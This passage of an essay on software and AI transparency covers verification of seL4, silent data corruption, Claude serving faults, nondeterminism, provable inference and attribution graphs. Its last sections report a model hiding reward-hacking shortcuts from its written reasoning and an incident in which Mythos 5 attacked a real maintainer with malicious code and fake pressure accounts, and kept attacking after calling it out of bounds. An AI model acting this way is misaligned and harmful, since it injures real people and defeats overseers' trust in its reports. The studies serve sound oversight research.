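Even testing every path would not be enough, because many different inputs can follow the same path. *seL4*, a 2010 article on software verification, gives the example of a one-line program that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16, covers both paths. But the program attempts to divide by zero if x is −1 and y is 0, or the other way round. The article counts these as the two remaining bugs, but there is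 at least one more. If x is −2,147,483,648, the smallest signed 32-bit integer, and y is −1, the result is too large to store.

Symons and Horner also argue that statistics cannot replace exhaustive testing, because the errors in branching software need not follow the distributions that statistical methods assume. This seems too strong. If testers draw inputs at random from a program's actual use, and 3,000 runs produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than about one use in 1,000. But this is still only input-output knowledge, and it may not hold for unusual cases.

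Whether untested paths matter depends on the program. As Symons and Horner point out, nobody needs to test an airbag controller at speeds above 300 miles per hour. But an untested path in a pacemaker could disturb the patient's heartbeat, so its designers usually keep the number of paths very low.

### What a programming language hides

A programmer writes only part of the code that the machine carries out. A high-level language such as Python replaces long sequences of machine instructions with short commands, and the programmer seldom sees those instructions. This makes programming far easier, but Creel notes that it also lets programmers make false assumptions about how the language will interpret a command.

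Her example is Python's ready-made functions for integration, the calculation of the area under a curve. One such function, in the SciPy library, takes a list of the curve's heights at evenly spaced points. Unless the programmer specifies the spacing, the function uses a spacing of 1. If the points are actually 0.1 apart, the result is ten times too large, and no error message appears. A scientist could trace her own code line by line without finding the mistake, because it lies in the mismatch between what she expected the function to do and what its developers wrote.

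Older languages have similar traps. Symons and Horner describe nbody6, a program that simulates the motion of stars and other bodies under gravity. Its 30,000 lines of Fortran combine numbers of different precision in about 10,000 places. Fortran permits this and converts the numbers by rules that few programmers think about. Removing these combinations changed the program's results.

A compiler can even change the method of calculation. Clang, a widely used C compiler, can replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with a few instructions based on the formula n(n+1)/2. Someone who has read the source code would then be wrong about how the machine calculates the sum, even though the code is clear.

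Writing a program twice can reveal hidden errors. Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017) did this in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, for a project that maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. They built two separate chains of programs to calculate the same quantities, such as how strongly galaxies cluster and how much the gravity of intervening matter distorts their images. One chain, CosmoSIS, used a standard cosmology package called CAMB, while the other, CosmoLike, used a rival package called CLASS.

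The scientists compared both the final results and intermediate ones, such as cosmic distances. They varied the 27 parameters one at a time. The first rounds "uncovered actual coding errors". Later rounds revealed differences in numerical details, including the accuracy of integration and how the programs estimated values between entries in look-up tables. By the end, the remaining difference was far smaller than the statistical uncertainty of the survey's data.

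Creel describes this as a comparison of CLASS with CAMB, and says that cosmologists had been unaware of the integration errors until then. Krause and colleagues, however, report comparing the two whole chains and do not attribute the errors to either package. Creel's broader point still holds, which is that skilled programmers with access to every line they had written needed to compare their code with a second program to discover that some of the lines were wrong.

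Comparing two programs cannot reveal a mistake they share. CLASS and CAMB used the same fitted formula for how matter clumps together on small scales, so an error in that formula would have affected both chains equally.

### Proving that the code is correct

The loop program has a different path for almost every n, more than four billion in all, but one statement explains nearly all of them: after k passes, the total is the sum of the first k numbers. Programmers call a statement that stays true on every pass an *invariant*. This one is true before the first pass, when the total is 0, and each pass preserves it by adding the next number. So when the loop ends after n passes, the total is the sum from 1 to n.

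Writing the proof out carefully also exposes the program's two faults, because one step holds only if the sum fits in 32 bits and another only if the loop ends. A program can have too many paths to test exhaustively without being hard to understand.

*Formal verification* applies this kind of reasoning to real software, with a computer checking every step of the proof. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, the program the 2010 article is named after. seL4 is a *kernel*, the core of an operating system. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can do almost unlimited damage.

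The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The most abstract description specifies what the kernel should do. For example, when several tasks are waiting to run, it allows the kernel to pick any of them, or none. A more detailed description specifies how the kernel chooses, by taking turns among the tasks with the highest priority. The C code implements that procedure with specific data structures. The team proved that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step the detailed description allows, and that every step in the detailed description corresponds to one the abstract description allows. The C code therefore never does anything the abstract description forbids, whatever calls other programs make to it.

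While connecting the code to the detailed description, the team found 160 bugs. Testing and other conventional checks had found only 16 of them. Many of the rest came from simple mistakes such as typing errors, but could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

The proof covered 7,500 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, compared with about two and a half to design and write the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six. Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for seL4, calculates that the 200,000 lines of proof would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. Even small changes to the code could require a lot of new proof work. One change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel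 depended on.

People wrote that proof by hand, but AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs too, so the 2009 figures are a poor guide to how much work verification takes today. The computer checks each step the same way whoever wrote the proof, so the guarantee is the same.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code all worked correctly. According to seL4's documentation, the team has since extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, where it no longer relies on the compiler being correct. The proofs still do not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on that problem.

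The seL4 project reports that its verified code has not departed from the specification in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proof had assumed to be correct. The project also cites tests of C compilers, in which researchers used six years of processor time to look for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested that never produced wrong code.

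Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". If the abstract description of seL4 left out a rule that its users needed, the kernel could break that rule and the proof would still hold.

Symons and Horner argue that no method could verify all software. They cite Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They also argue that a specification involving arithmetic has infinitely many mathematical interpretations, and checking each would take forever. This second argument is less convincing, because one finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof about the loop covers every n for which its conditions hold. Turing's result also doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, as the seL4 team did.

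A proof can also give different people different kinds of knowledge. The seL4 team had to identify about 80 invariants, which accounted for most of the work on the more abstract half of the proof. One is that every object in the kernel's memory must have an entry in a certain record. Anyone who knows such facts and which parts of the code rely on them has a good deal of structural transparency. But a manufacturer could install seL4 knowing only the abstract description and that a computer had accepted the proof, and could predict what the kernel would do without knowing how the code did it. If an AI system had found the invariants and nobody had studied them, everyone might be in the same position.

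## Run transparency: knowing what happened on one execution

The proof that seL4's code is correct assumes that the hardware works. If the hardware fails, correct code can still return a wrong result, and someone has to examine that run to find out why.

Run transparency covers the input, the hardware, the machine code that the compiler produced, the settings and the random choices in one execution. Suppose a weather program predicts sunshine for Saturday, then a day later predicts a storm. A weather station may have sent a different temperature. The forecasters may have moved the program to another computer, updated the compiler, or changed a setting such as the length of the time step. The program may also make random choices, which computers usually generate from a starting number called a *seed*. The same seed always produces the same choices, so a new seed could also explain the change.

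### Cosmic rays and arrest records

Creel's hardware example is telescopes that ride balloons high into the atmosphere to measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left from the early universe. Cosmic rays flip bits in the telescopes' electronics and corrupt their data, much as one did in the sum that came out as 954. Engineers therefore use "space-qualified" circuits, which are less prone to flips and can detect and repair those that occur. A simple way to repair a flip is to store each bit three times and go by the majority, so that 1, 0, 1 counts as 1.

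Creel's other example is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. Courts use these scores when they set bail and pass sentence. The scores often depend on how many times the police have arrested the defendant. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race than another for the same crimes, the scores will be racially skewed. Creel argues that nobody could discover this skew from the algorithm or the code, and she treats it as a failure of run transparency.

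Skew in arrest data is probably not a problem with a run. Suppose two people have each committed four burglaries. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where half of all burglaries lead to an arrest, and the other lives where only a quarter do. Their records show two arrests and one arrest, so a program that adds ten points for each arrest gives them 20 and 10 points. A complete record of both runs would show that the program received the correct number of arrests and added up the points correctly. Finding the skew requires comparing arrests with actual offending, and neither run contains any information about actual offending.

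Creel could reply that her definition includes the input data, and that knowing the data properly means knowing how people collected them. She does say that finding the skew requires knowing how the data were collected and how they are distributed. But then run transparency would include knowledge of how the police patrol a city, which goes far beyond "knowledge of the program as it was actually run". It seems better to distinguish what the input was from where it came from. If a clerk types 13 arrests instead of 3, the error belongs to that run, and a log of the input would reveal it. The skew in policing affects every run, and would remain if the court had a clerk do the calculation instead of the program. Past arrests may also have shaped the program itself, if its developers fitted it to old records, but the fitting happened in a different run.

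### Silent data corruption

Cosmic rays can cause hardware errors, and so can defects in the processor. Some defects cause miscalculations only at certain temperatures or under a heavy load. When hardware returns a wrong result without an error message, engineers call it *silent data corruption*. Engineers at Meta and Google described the problem in their data centres in 2021. It has since become a concern for people who train *language models*, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training a large one can occupy thousands of processors for months, so even rare defects are likely to matter. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model. Google estimated that silent corruption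 occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines always produced exactly the same numbers, and any difference had to come from a fault.

Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst one, almost 3% of the numbers in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while three machines made no errors in that test. Errors also came in bursts. One machine trained its model without error for 450 steps before the weights began to drift from those of its healthy partner.

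Engineers usually monitor training by watching the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the correct ones. In these experiments the loss hardly revealed the faults. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, even as the models' weights moved further apart.

Ma and colleagues also took an existing model, Mistral 7B, and trained it further on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than they would have after reshuffling the training questions. But on one set of questions, one faulty machine produced a model that got every answer wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. The loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover.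 The same faulty machine produced normal models on other sets of questions.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger to a large training run, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, whereas a real run would have one or two faulty machines among thousands. But the models were small and trained only briefly, which Ma and colleagues suggest may be why they saw no jumps in the loss when training from scratch.

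They also found that observing a run closely can change it. One machine made errors at every step when they compared its results with the healthy machine's once per step, but very rarely when they compared them after every part of the calculation. The pauses for comparison reduced the load on the processors, which made the defect less likely to show.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by creating the faults themselves. They trained two small language models and, at 1% of the training steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. In most parts of the network, the flips made the loss jump, but later training gradually undid the damage. The exception was the part that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the current one. Flips there barely moved the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. An engineer who watched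 for sudden jumps would therefore miss the most harmful faults.

Their remedy is to carry out the vulnerable calculation twice and compare the results, with checks that need less computation elsewhere. This added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Repeating a calculation on the same processor works well against a stray cosmic ray, but it could fail against a defect that causes the same mistake both times. Ma and colleagues say that defects in individual machines are the usual cause of silent corruption in large-scale training. They suggest having a spare set of processors repeat part of the others' work.

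### Three faults in serving Claude

Faults can also arise after training, when a company runs a finished model for its customers. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. The following month, the company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that three separate faults had overlapped.

The first problem, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, ones that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

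About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests were not independent, because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people got consistently bad answers while others noticed nothing.

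The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. A language model calculates a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. From 25 August, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

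The third fault lay in the compiler for the same chips, and it had a longer history:

1. Claude calculated the probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handled those faster. As a result, two parts of the program could disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration.
2. Anthropic's engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
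3. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to deal with the disagreement properly, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
4. The workaround had been hiding another error. To save time, the program used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and on these chips that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The error appeared only with certain model configurations and certain *batch sizes*, the number of requests that a server processes together. It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed that the error had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other versions. Its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as well. They then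 switched to an exact method, which took little extra time.

Anthropic published the share of requests affected only for the routing fault.

Studying Claude's weights could not have revealed any of these faults, because the weights had not changed and most users were getting normal answers from them. Knowing the rule for choosing the next token would not have helped either, since the rule was sound but the chips failed to carry it out.

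The routing software and the compiler are programs too, so anyone with structural transparency about them could have predicted the trouble. A fault in the run of one program can thus be a fault in the code of another. But even a perfect understanding of both programs would not tell a particular user why her answer on 31 August was bad. She would need to know which server handled her request, with what settings, and how many other requests were in the batch.

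Anthropic's engineers had trouble getting this kind of information themselves. The company's privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations, so they often could not examine the bad answers. Their standard tests did not show the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

### Different answers with randomness switched off

Language models normally choose the next token at random, according to the probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers. Setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token. Even then, answers vary in practice between runs with the same weights and prompt.

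The explanation begins with how computers store numbers that are not whole. In *floating-point* arithmetic, a computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a record of where the point goes, as in scientific notation. When it adds a very large number to a very small one, the small one can vanish. The result of an addition therefore depends on the order:

```
(10^20 − 10^20) + 1 = 1
10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) = 0
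```

The usual 64-bit format stores only about 16 significant digits, and the numbers it can represent near 10^20 are 16,384 apart. So −10^20 + 1 rounds back to −10^20.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives a more striking example. The researchers added 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The correct sum is 0, but they got 102 different results.

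A language model normally processes text using routines that add numbers in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was exactly the same each time. Many engineers had assumed that a model's outputs vary between runs because the chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines found that this is not the cause.

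The order of addition changes when the batch size changes. A graphics chip has many cores, and when there are plenty of requests, it is fastest for each core to compute a whole sum. With few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. For example, the correct answer to 10^20 + 1 − 10^20 + 1 is 2. A single core working from left to right loses the first 1 to rounding but keeps the second, and gets 1. If two cores take two numbers each, they get 10^20 and −10^20, which add up to 0.

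The differences in a real model are much smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Once one token differs, all the tokens after it may differ too. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment, though not on the content of their requests.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

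The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, if the software has to split a sum of 1,000 numbers, it can always use pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, and leave some cores idle if necessary, instead of dividing the numbers equally among the free cores. After Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a language model adds up long lists of numbers to work this way, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

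The change made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first version with a fixed order took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The researchers had not tried hard to make it fast, so these figures are weak evidence of how small the slowdown could be. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, had adopted the same approach.

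The remedy applies to only one kind of machine at a time. A different graphics chip or a new software version may still give a different answer.

### Replaying a run

When the order of addition is fixed, a company can reproduce an answer exactly from a log of the prompt, settings, seed, chip type, and versions of the weights and software. It no longer has to record how many other people were using the server. If a customer complains, an engineer can rerun the model with the logged details and compare the two answers token by token.

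A mismatch would point to something that happened only the first time, such as a flipped bit or a request that went to the wrong server. But a match would not show that the answer was right, since a compiler error would probably produce the same wrong answer twice. The engineer could look for a compiler error by replaying the run on a different type of chip, but she would then have to work out whether any difference came from a fault or from harmless rounding.

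Customers usually can't do any of this, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a customer receives only text. She cannot tell whether the company used the model it advertised, substituted a cheaper version with less precise weights, or cut the answer short.

### Proving what a model returned

Cryptography offers a way to check a run without repeating it. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that it calculates from the weights. It cannot later switch to other weights without the code failing to match. With each answer y, it then supplies a proof that

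```
y = F(W, x, r)
```

where W stands for the weights behind the commitment, x for the prompt, r for the random seed and F for the procedure that turns them into an answer. The customer can check the proof with far less work than running the model, and without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, cryptographers call it *zero-knowledge*.

A much older check shows how verifying a calculation can take less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that the product of two tables A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, is C. Calculating the product directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random column v of 4,096 zeros and ones, multiply B by v, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times v. This takes about 50 million multiplications.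 If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 checks, each with a new random column, would miss the error less than once in a million. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks that cover every step of the model, not only the multiplications.

These proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR*, a 2025 paper on checking language models, cites a 2024 system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. One proof can cover a whole answer, because a model can process finished text in a single pass. One estimate, that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, instead assumes a separate proof for each token.

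Proving a run has since become much cheaper. Solberg's system proves a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model. The published systems compared in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

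The two new systems prove different things. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that it checks only one token per proof by default and does not check random choices. If a company cut an answer short, the proof would still be valid for the shorter answer. Solberg's own system covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. But it is not zero-knowledge, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out the weights, so it is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Each proof for 4,096 tokens also takes up about 135 megabytes, which might be acceptable to an auditor but not to an ordinary user.

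Both systems have to avoid floating-point arithmetic, because a proof needs a procedure with exactly one correct result. They replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which the company must then serve to its customers. Solberg found that, on a standard collection of text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agreed on the most probable next token only 86.3% of the time. The disagreements may often be harmless, since whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge. Still, the proof covers only the replacement, not the model the developers trained. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that works with ordinary floating-point models by checking the rounding in each operation. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of more than three million pieces of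 correct calculation.

A company can avoid nearly all of the computation needed to prove a run if its customers accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to a full trace of the run and then reveals only a small part for checking. Committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving a run of the same model with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the internal numbers of different models differ, as well as on cryptography.

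Requiring a full proof would have exposed the compiler error in Claude, because the company could not have proved that the chips were computing F when they no longer were. It would not have shown that the compiler was the cause. A proof also would not help the defendant with the skewed risk score, since the program did calculate that score from his arrests.

Solberg's system builds a trace of the run to prove it. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the trace contains about 600 billion numbers, and the auditor can check the answer without reading them.

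## What a complete record of a run leaves out

Suppose a bank's language model advises against a loan, and the bank gives the rejected applicant a full trace of the run, with a proof that every number in it is correct. She can rule out flipped bits, misrouted requests and compiler errors, but she still doesn't know why the model advised against the loan.

### The length of a trace

A *dense* network uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition, it performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Someone reading one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 4,400 years for a single token, and about 1.3 million years for an answer of 300 tokens. These are underestimates because they leave out processing the prompt and the operations that compare tokens with one another.

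A network's trace is hard to understand for reasons besides its length. A trace of the loop program for n = 1,000,000 contains a million additions, but a person who read the first few totals (1, 3, 6, 10, 15) could guess the rule and skip to the end to check it. A network's trace has no such obvious pattern. The network multiplies by the same tables of weights in the same order whether the prompt concerns a loan or a poem, so the list of operations reveals almost nothing about the applicant's case. The information specific to her is in the numbers, which have no labels. A programmer named one variable in the loop program `total`, but nobody named the 5,000th number in the network's 40th layer, and it may not stand for any single thing.

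A computer could search the trace far faster than a person, but someone would have to tell it what to look for.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to pick out and label some of the parts of a run that contributed most to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

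In one of their examples, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the main steps from the prompt to the answer:

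1. They trained a *replacement model*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. The replacement model, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* introduces, imitates the layers of neurons using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise.
2. They ran the prompt and noted which features were active. To label a feature, they looked at other texts that activate it. If those texts were all about Texas, they called it a "Texas" feature.
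3. They corrected for the replacement model's mistakes on this prompt by adding "error nodes", which make up the difference between its internal numbers and the original's. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their size gives an idea of how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copied the original model's *attention patterns*, which determine how strongly each token draws on the earlier ones, and held them fixed.
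4. They calculated the links, meaning how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the probability of the answer.
5. They pruned the graph, removing features and links that contributed little, and grouped similar features by hand.
6. They tested the graph by intervening in the original model. They suppressed a group of features and checked whether the other features and the answer changed as expected.

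In the graph for this prompt, the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, which combined with the "capital" features to produce "Austin". A shortcut also bypassed the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

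The labels in step 2 come from other runs. Someone with only the trace of the Dallas run could see that a certain feature was active, but not that it had anything to do with Texas. Explaining even one run therefore depends on knowing how the model behaves on many others.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how the model completes "36+59=". They recorded how active each relevant feature was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the model uses two paths at once to add the numbers.

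One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

This works because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The next closest are 85 and 105, which are 7 and 13 away. In general, if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by no more than 4, only one number fits. The model therefore doesn't need to carry a digit from one column to the next.

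When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, which Marr's cash register also uses. But the graph they drew for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that made its predictions more accurate, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

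The last-digit feature is also active in texts that aren't arithmetic exercises. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to fill in the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the label "adds a 6 and a 9" describes what the feature does in general, not only in the sums where the researchers first noticed it.

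### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

When a graph lacks a feature, it can be hard to know why. The researchers found that in about half of the rhyming poems they studied, the model activated features for the last word of a line, such as "rabbit", before it began to write the line. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned in a way that the replacement model failed to capture.

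Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides part of the process. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", the features for opposites influenced the answer largely by changing which tokens the model attended to, and the graph could not show this. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to also explain attention patterns. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have rebuilt the tools for small models with public weights, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Outsiders can therefore try the technique, though not on Claude.

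More seriously, the replacement model might reach the right answer by different steps from the original. It could go straight from Dallas to Austin where the original goes through Texas, or go through Texas where the original does not. LIME has the same problem, since a simple model can match a complicated one without working in the same way. Attribution graphs have an advantage over LIME because researchers can test them by intervening inside the original model. But Lindsey and colleagues concede that some of these tests could not have failed. For technical reasons, when they suppress a feature, its effects on other features up to a certain layer are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

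### Why written reasoning is not a trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The bank could give the applicant this text, which she could read in a few minutes. The stated reason might be that her income was too low for the size of the loan.

The model produces this text the same way it produces any other, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, so the text is not a short version of the trace. If a programmer adds a line to the loop program that prints the running total, the printed number has to be the total, because the line reads the same variable that the program uses to calculate the sum. The model's sentence about her income has no such connection to the calculations that led to its advice.

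The text is also far too small to be a full record of the run. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most 17 bits of information, while a model with 70 billion weights performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to choose it.

Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. When the model multiplies two long numbers, for example, it can write down intermediate results and use them later. Changing one of those results might well change the answer. The text is then part of the computation, but it doesn't record the steps between one token and the next.

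Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without a matching change in the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected how training adjusted its weights. Google looked for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

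Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the start, so training on the reasoning probably caused the change.

Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because the model's solutions contained evidence of them. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts by the end of training.

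### Replaying a run with one fact changed

An exact replay keeps everything the same, so at best it reproduces the original answer. To find out whether a particular fact affected that answer, someone has to change the fact and run the model again.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in July 2026. It was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks on targets set up for the purpose, but the model instead tried to attack a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

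During the test, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated and part of the exercise, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The record of the run included the model's false statements, but AISI could not tell from it whether the model would still have attacked if it had identified the maintainer as real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks it periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They made as many as 16 edits to it, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the model was on the real internet. They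 let the model continue from this summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the replies to the model's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.

The edits did not lower the rate of attack. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay.

The model's answers to direct questions did change when the researchers gave it the same edited summaries and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With more edits, it gave this answer more often, but it still went on attacking when they let it continue the task.

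In a further test, the researchers kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It then attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it was clearly much lower than before. This makes the main result more convincing, because if no edit had made any difference, the model might have been ignoring the summary, or the replay might have been too crude to register a change. Evidently the model did respond to an instruction in the summary, but not to the facts about the maintainer alone.

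The experiment differed from the original run by more than the one change being tested. The model worked from a summary instead of the full text, and a simulator replied to its commands, which the model may sometimes have noticed. The result also has more than one explanation. The facts about the maintainer may have had no influence on what the model did, or the model may have explained them away while working on the task, even though it accepted them when asked. The researchers changed what the model read but did not directly change how the network represented the maintainer internally. An intervention like the one that turned Texas into California might distinguish between the two explanations, if someone could find the right features.

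### What a changed run adds to a log

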